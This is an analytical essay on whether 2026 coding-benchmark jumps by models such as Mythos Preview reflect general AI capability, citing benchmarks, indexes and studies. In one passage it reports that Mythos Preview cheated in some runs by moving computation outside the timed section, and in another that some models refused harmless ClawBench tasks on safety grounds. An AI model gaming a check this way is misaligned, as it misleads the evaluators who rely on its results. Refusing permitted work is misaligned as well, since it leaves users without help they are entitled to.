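Most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index measure how well a model exploits a known weakness in software. To measure how well models find weaknesses, Epoch AI had to rely on data from real use, which raises the same problem as the June chart. Among 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities found was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they were also searching much harder. On curl, a heavily checked software library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

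### The same tests at every release

Anthropic also repeats some tests with each new model. These are less independent than METR's because Anthropic designs, runs and reports them, but their tasks stay the same even when its staff's workload changes.

In one test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

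The speed-up grew steadily, by about a third per month from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and about a quarter per month from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, although the first and last results alone look like a huge leap. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and considers comparisons between models more useful than the absolute figure. Even those comparisons can understate progress, because the easiest improvements come first.

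The other tests that the system card reports for all three models give a different picture:

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI training code, average | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Speeding up a low-level chip program, best result | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 |
| Training a four-legged robot, highest score | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
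| Writing a new compiler, complex tests passed | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Internal research suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.650 |

On the last five, Opus 4.6 did about as well as Opus 4.5 or worse, and Mythos Preview did clearly better. A real jump at Mythos Preview would produce this pattern, and no change in users or workload can explain it.

These are still only five tests, and two of the rows show a best result, which depends partly on luck. The harness also affected the results a great deal. On the chip program, Opus 4.6 reached a 427-times speedup in an experimental harness, more than Mythos Preview reached in the standard one. Mythos Preview also cheated in some runs. In the training-code test, it moved the computation outside the timed section. Anthropic excluded such runs, and people checked the highest-scoring runs.

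An outside partner found a similar improvement on an unpublished machine-learning problem. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The partner noted that the problem was unusually easy to check.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's other repeated test is about judgment. Its researchers took 129 moments from real Claude Code sessions when a person chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. They showed each model only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's.

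The judge preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so these results don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the researchers. In the bias check, which used 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, so the judge doesn't simply prefer whatever a Claude writes, though it might still prefer one Claude to another.

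The 13-point gain is likely to be real. Its margin of error would be about 12 points if the two models had faced separate sets of 129 moments, and it is probably smaller because they faced the same ones. But the two figures are about five months apart, with Opus 4.6 in between, so some or all of the gain may have come before Mythos Preview. The gain is also much smaller than the 50-point rise on open-ended tasks over much the same period, so judgment may have improved less than the ability to complete a vague task.

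### A bigger model

Mythos Preview is a larger model than Opus, in a new and more expensive tier. *How good is Mythos?* puts its price per token (a short piece of text) at four to five times that of GPT-5.5. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Mythos Preview doesn't break the trend once you account for its size and the time since the previous model.

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and conceded that it was weaker (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the old trend line on Anthropic's index. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes this as confirmation that Mythos Preview's lead came from its size. In late May, Anthropic (2026) still ranked Mythos Preview above the newly released Opus 4.8.

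Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to specific advances by its human researchers, but keeps the details secret. Both explanations could be true. But if the advances had been easy to apply to any model, Opus 4.7 should have benefited more, unless its training was too far along to include them.

A gain from size is still real for anyone who can use the model. But a larger model costs more to use, and a company can't add a new size tier with every release.

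### Back to the open-ended line

The index also gives a rough idea of how much Mythos Preview could have raised the line on the June chart. Success on open-ended tasks rose from about 26% in November to 76% in May. At the usual pace, it would have reached about 50%.

Mythos Preview came out about four and a half months after Opus 4.5 and was 5 to 7 months ahead of the Claude trend, which puts it 9.5 to 11.5 months of ordinary progress ahead of Opus 4.5. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the simple S-curve predicts that Mythos Preview would succeed 65% to 72% of the time on tasks where Opus 4.5 succeeded 26% of the time. The same calculation for Opus 4.7 gives about 48%.

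The estimate assumes that a month of progress on the index corresponds to a month of progress on METR's time horizon, and that vague tasks become easier at the same rate as long ones. Both assumptions are shaky. Still, Mythos Preview could account for most of the rise if Anthropic's staff used it for most of their open-ended work, but if they mostly used Opus 4.7, something else must have contributed a lot. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing separate success rates for sessions on each model.

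## Whether a jump in coding shows a general gain in capability

Suppose Anthropic published success rates for each model, and they showed that Mythos Preview alone had raised the open-ended line by 40 points. Many readers would conclude that AI in general had taken a leap. That conclusion takes four steps:

1. The model improved, and not just the sessions, the users or the judge.
2. It improved at several kinds of coding work.
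3. Those kinds of coding represent work in general.
4. So the model's general capability rose, meaning its ability across many unrelated kinds of task.

The imagined figures would settle step 1. Steps 2 and 3 need evidence of their own.

### Different kinds of coding

All four lines on Anthropic's June chart rose, but the chart sorts tasks mainly by difficulty, so it can't show whether the gain covered debugging, database work and interface design alike. When Yan and Kjolstad sorted tasks by the part of a program each task changed, Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 55 points in one class and by a single task in another.

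OpenAI found similarly wide differences in the work of its own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its researchers use coding agents, estimates how often agents complete a task on their own. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, adds two more of the company's figures:

| Kind of work | Success without help |
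|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

These figures are levels rather than gains, so they don't show that any one model improved unevenly. But the gaps are wide enough that moving a tenth of the tasks from the last kind of work to the first would raise the overall rate by about 5 points.

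Step 2 is probably true for Mythos Preview. The model also did better than its predecessors on Anthropic's fixed tests of compilers, chip programs and forecasting, which have little in common except that they all involve code.

### Scores on unlike tests rise together

The best argument for step 3 is that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means that both put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation is 0.79 for pairs from the same field, such as maths, and 0.68 for pairs from different fields. A coding score therefore predicts a maths score almost as well as another maths score would.

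Epoch AI points out that much of this agreement can come from age, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything. The invented ranking below covers three generations of two models each, with 1 as the weakest:

| Model | Generation | Rank in coding | Rank in maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 3 | 6 | 5 |

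The rank correlation is 0.83, higher than either of Epoch AI's medians. Yet within each generation, the model that scores higher on coding scores lower on maths, and a company that replaced E with F would raise its coding scores and lower its maths scores. We therefore can't infer much about a single release from a high correlation over several years.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the structure behind these correlations. It uses principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The first sum captures about half the variation. Every benchmark has a positive weight in it, and the weights are similar, as we would expect if a single general capability affected all the scores. For example, GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has a weight of 0.30, and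 SWE-bench Verified has a weight of 0.23.

The second sum is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models score high on it if they are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but bad at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models are all Claudes, and GPT-5 scores lowest, so the writer named the sum "Claudiness".

This finding makes it harder to read the June chart as evidence of a general gain, because it suggests that Anthropic had improved its models' ability to act as agents without an equal gain in maths. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had caught up with GPT-5.4 in maths, at least in school-level competitions. But we can't tell from the scores whether better coding led to better maths or Anthropic worked on both.

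Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can improve only that ability. In the "contingent" one, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability. A jump in coding is evidence of a jump in legal research only if the deep explanation is right. If the contingent one is right, whether legal research also improved depends on whether the company worked on it.

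Earlier studies disagree on the number of underlying abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 analysis that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found one. It attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests, which may not cover everything that matters. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in psychology describes how strongly abilities correlate, not how many someone has. A model that acquires skills one at a time becomes more useful, but a gain in coding still doesn't predict gains in its other skills.

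Agreement between indexes is weaker evidence than it seems. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post on the vertical axes of AI progress charts, argues that people design benchmarks around what current models can nearly do. If so, the same measurement artefact could explain the 2024 acceleration in both Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons.

### ARC-AGI-3

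To tell the two possibilities apart, Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with no answers in the training data, and checking whether scores on it rise with scores on the others. ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When it appeared in March 2026, Mowshowitz, in *AI #161 Part 1*, quoted a description of it as "the only unsaturated agentic AI benchmark".

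According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best model scored 0.5% when the benchmark came out. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, and this is the figure to use for comparisons. Astra scored 99.9% the same day on another harness, which had features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

A gain of 62 points in six months on games makes it implausible that progress in 2026 was confined to software. It is weaker evidence of a jump at a single release, because the two scores come from different companies' models and Claude Opus 5 had already reached 30% in July. Developers also had six months to train their models on similar games. Games resemble code in an important way, because a program can check whether the player has won.

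AI has also improved a great deal in mathematics, but mistakes there are easy to catch, as they are in programming. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* a rush of AI proofs in November, including one of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpoge. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten that proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Robot tasks are a less clear test of general capability. In *Import AI 466*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a set of robot tasks that took people working with a Claude model 181 minutes. In May, Opus 4.7 working alone completed all but one in under ten minutes. It couldn't return a ball to its starting position, which people had also found hard. An agent like this presumably controls the robot by writing code, so the result may show how far coding skill extends rather than a separate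 physical skill.

### Why coding could run ahead

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, written when OpenAI's o3 was current, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argues that benchmark gains shouldn't be read as general progress. He says laboratories treat popular benchmarks as "training goals". They pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical to the test questions, though they don't train on the questions themselves. On this account, a rise in benchmark scores from 5% to 90% in eighteen months shows that laboratories worked on that kind of task. Lambert expects AI to keep spreading into new fields, but only where researchers direct their effort.

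By contrast, when he and his colleagues trained the Tülu 3 model, a small set of instruction-following examples also improved its maths and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, so although skills can carry over, a developer can't count on it.

Anthropic's live sessions are harder to train for than a public benchmark, because nobody knows what next month's bugs will be. But Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it has a strong incentive to train on work like its customers' and its own.

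Models are also unusually easy to train on coding. A developer can give a model a bug, let it try a hundred fixes, run the tests after each one and adjust the model to make the successful attempts more likely, all on a computer and without waiting for anyone. There is no comparable way to check whether a model's advice to a struggling restaurant was good. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam groups parts of programming with chess, Go and formal maths, where machines can produce unlimited practice material and check the results almost perfectly. He expects AI to become superhuman in such fields without becoming superhuman everywhere.

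*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* takes this argument further. It claims that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise on. Learning faster from each example wouldn't help without examples, it argues, and simulations can't fill the gap, partly because AI researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand. The claim about practice is doubtful, because language models picked up translation and summarising from ordinary web text and beat specialised systems that engineers had built for those tasks. We don't yet know whether running a restaurant can be learned in the same way or requires practice, like Go.

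Differences between capability indexes suggest that coding may be improving faster than other skills. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's November assessment found Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index shows much less acceleration. According to iXBT, it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while maths has more influence on Epoch AI's.

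If that guess is right, part of Anthropic's acceleration is specific to coding. Another part may come from Anthropic catching up with other companies in fields where it was behind. METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports a warning that the index covers work that is easy to check and could overstate the real improvement.

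### Booking, buying and applying

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, all in the same harness, on 153 everyday online tasks outside coding and maths, such as booking an appointment or applying for a job. The tasks used 144 real websites. A person completed each task first, and the researchers noted the final request that the browser sent. When an agent sent the matching request, their software recorded and blocked it to avoid placing a real order. A judge model then compared the agent's work with the person's.

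Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall but completed only a third of the tasks. It also didn't lead in every category. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Category | Tasks | Most completed | Completed by Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | 52 | 23 (Sonnet 4.6) | 23 |
| Work | 21 | 8 (GLM-5) | 4 |
| Development | 18 | 5 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 2 |
| Social | 18 | 7 (Sonnet 4.6) | 7 |
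| Academic | 14 | 7 (Sonnet 4.6) | 7 |
| Travel | 13 | 4 (Qwen 3.5, Gemini 3 Flash) | 3 |
| Pets | 11 | 2 (four models) | 2 |
| Finance | 6 | 3 (Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5) | 3 |

Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge, but this doesn't appear to explain its high score. Human reviewers passed slightly more of its attempts than the judge did, 34.6% against 33.3%.

A model can score very well on other tests and still do badly at ordinary online errands. GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad but 6.5% on ClawBench. ClawBench scores were low partly because websites often blocked agents as bots and some models refused harmless tasks on safety grounds. Both kinds of failure leave the task undone, but neither shows that the model was incapable of doing it.

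The fact that different models lead in different categories is weak evidence against a general capability. GLM-5 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 19 points on work tasks, but the margin of error is about 27 points if the two results were separate samples. A general capability would also only make a model's scores tend to go together, so different models could still lead in different categories. The main limitation is that Zhang and colleagues compared rival models at one time. Testing whether a coding jump carries over would require comparing a model with its predecessor, on enough tasks in each category to measure the change.

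### OpenAI's research tasks

A model can also become more capable without changing much of what people get done. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers some evidence on real work. A classifier sorted tasks from the company's researchers by how long a person would need, and judged the outcome where it could find evidence of one. From January to July, success generally rose across several task lengths, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once.

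Naam drew a gloomier conclusion from the same charts. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. He estimated that over the whole seven months they had an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July looked much like the average.

The two readings are compatible, because the 80% horizon depends mostly on short tasks. OpenAI's November figures show what happened on long ones:

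| Time a person would need | March | October | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 1.0 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 1.3 |

If typical task lengths are 3 and 6 hours, the simple S-curve gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes for both March figures, and of 2.6 and 3.2 hours for the October figures. That is a doubling every 3.8 to 4.6 months, close to the pace METR and others find on benchmarks. If the curve also held for short tasks, the 80% horizon in October would have been 40 to 50 minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates only 16 minutes from the November report, even after allowing for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools.

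The agents seem to have become much better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones. This is fast progress for people who check the results, but not for people who want to delegate work without checking it.

Naam mainly questions the level of benchmark horizons. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the one he finds at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as the nine minutes he finds at Google. Some of that gap comes from how the tasks were timed. METR timed people who were new to the code, while OpenAI's staff know theirs, and Naam allows that this could account for a factor of up to ten. That would still leave a factor of three or four, which is a reason not to assume that a benchmark horizon holds in everyday work.

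The trend on long tasks is also hard to interpret because, as OpenAI warns, its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Its September report shows large increases in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in November, which would raise the overall rates. OpenAI also reports that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower them. Without success rates for each kind of work within each length class, nobody outside OpenAI can separate these effects.

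### How an automation index can leap

On Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of work that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. This share has the same kind of threshold as a success rate, so a task in which Claude does slightly too little to count as leading adds nothing to it.

Suppose a task counts as led when AI does at least 70% of it. Suppose also that AI's share varies from task to task in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Equal steps in the average then have very unequal effects:

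| AI's average share of a task | Tasks that AI leads |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.6% |
| 64% | 27% |
| 83% | 90% |

With these invented numbers, the index rises from under 1% to about a quarter when the average share rises by only 19 points. Another 19 points would bring the index to 90%, after which the growth would have to stop. According to Mowshowitz, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such an extrapolation assumes a great deal about tasks that are still far from the threshold. Naam notes that Anthropic's chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks, but doing none with full autonomy.

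The Claude models that rate the tasks may also overestimate Claude's share of the work. This bias is unlikely to explain a 26-fold rise unless the rating models changed during the same period.

The pace of research rose much less than the index. In September Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of that pace. In November METR estimated that it had roughly doubled, but the estimate included models that Anthropic hadn't released, and METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace was possible. In informal polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence.

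Even if the staff were right, the company as a whole could have sped up far less. If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, a project that took 100 days takes 50 + 4 = 54, so the pace rises by a factor of only 1.85. Speeding up the first half further would never bring the factor above 2. The remaining half might consist of waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run.

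OpenAI's researchers told the company that people had supplied essentially all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, while models helped to implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on the first stage of training had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher doubted that people would keep their advantage over models for long.

The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is also in dispute. METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, and is confident that training compute didn't grow faster than before. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Spending covers more than training compute, so both explanations could be partly right.

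### More code, few more releases

The gap between activity and results also appears outside AI companies. In research reported by MIT Sloan in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would now involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. The extra code could have gone into better products or unreleased experiments, or it could still be waiting for review. The code could be good in any of these cases. A task-class chart could correctly show agents completing far more tasks while the amount of software people use barely changes.

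*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case about AI research. It says that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, and that it is unclear how much productivity rises with scores once people have to fit the tools into real work. It recommends also tracking things like how researchers divide their time and how often errors slip past human review.

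### Results that would support each reading

After a jump in coding, there are three main possibilities. The model may have improved only at coding, it may have improved at all work that is easy to check, or it may have improved generally. Testing the new model and its predecessor on four kinds of task would help to separate them:

| Tasks | Coding only | Checkable work only | General gain |
|---|---|---|---|
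| Coding tasks written after both models finished training | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| New maths problems and unfamiliar games | Flat | Rises | Rises |
| Plans, advice and designs that experts grade without knowing which model wrote them | Flat | Flat | Rises |
| Long jobs with changing goals and other people involved | Flat | Flat | Rises |

The 2026 evidence from ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematical proofs is strong enough to reject the first possibility for the field as a whole. It isn't yet enough to choose between the other two, because few tests cover the bottom half of the table. Even a rise there might not show a general gain, since a company could get the same result by training separately on business plans. The best evidence for a general gain would be a rise in several fields that the developer could show it hadn't worked on.

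A model's practical effects have to be measured separately, for example by the number of finished products, the time from idea to release, and the repairs needed afterwards. Even if these stay flat, the model may have improved generally, because organisations take time to change how they work.

Researchers still rely on odd experiments to test the messiest work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes simulated vending machines, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. These trials can reveal kinds of failure that benchmarks miss, but they can't yet produce a success rate precise enough to show a jump, because a café can't be rerun a hundred times under the same conditions.
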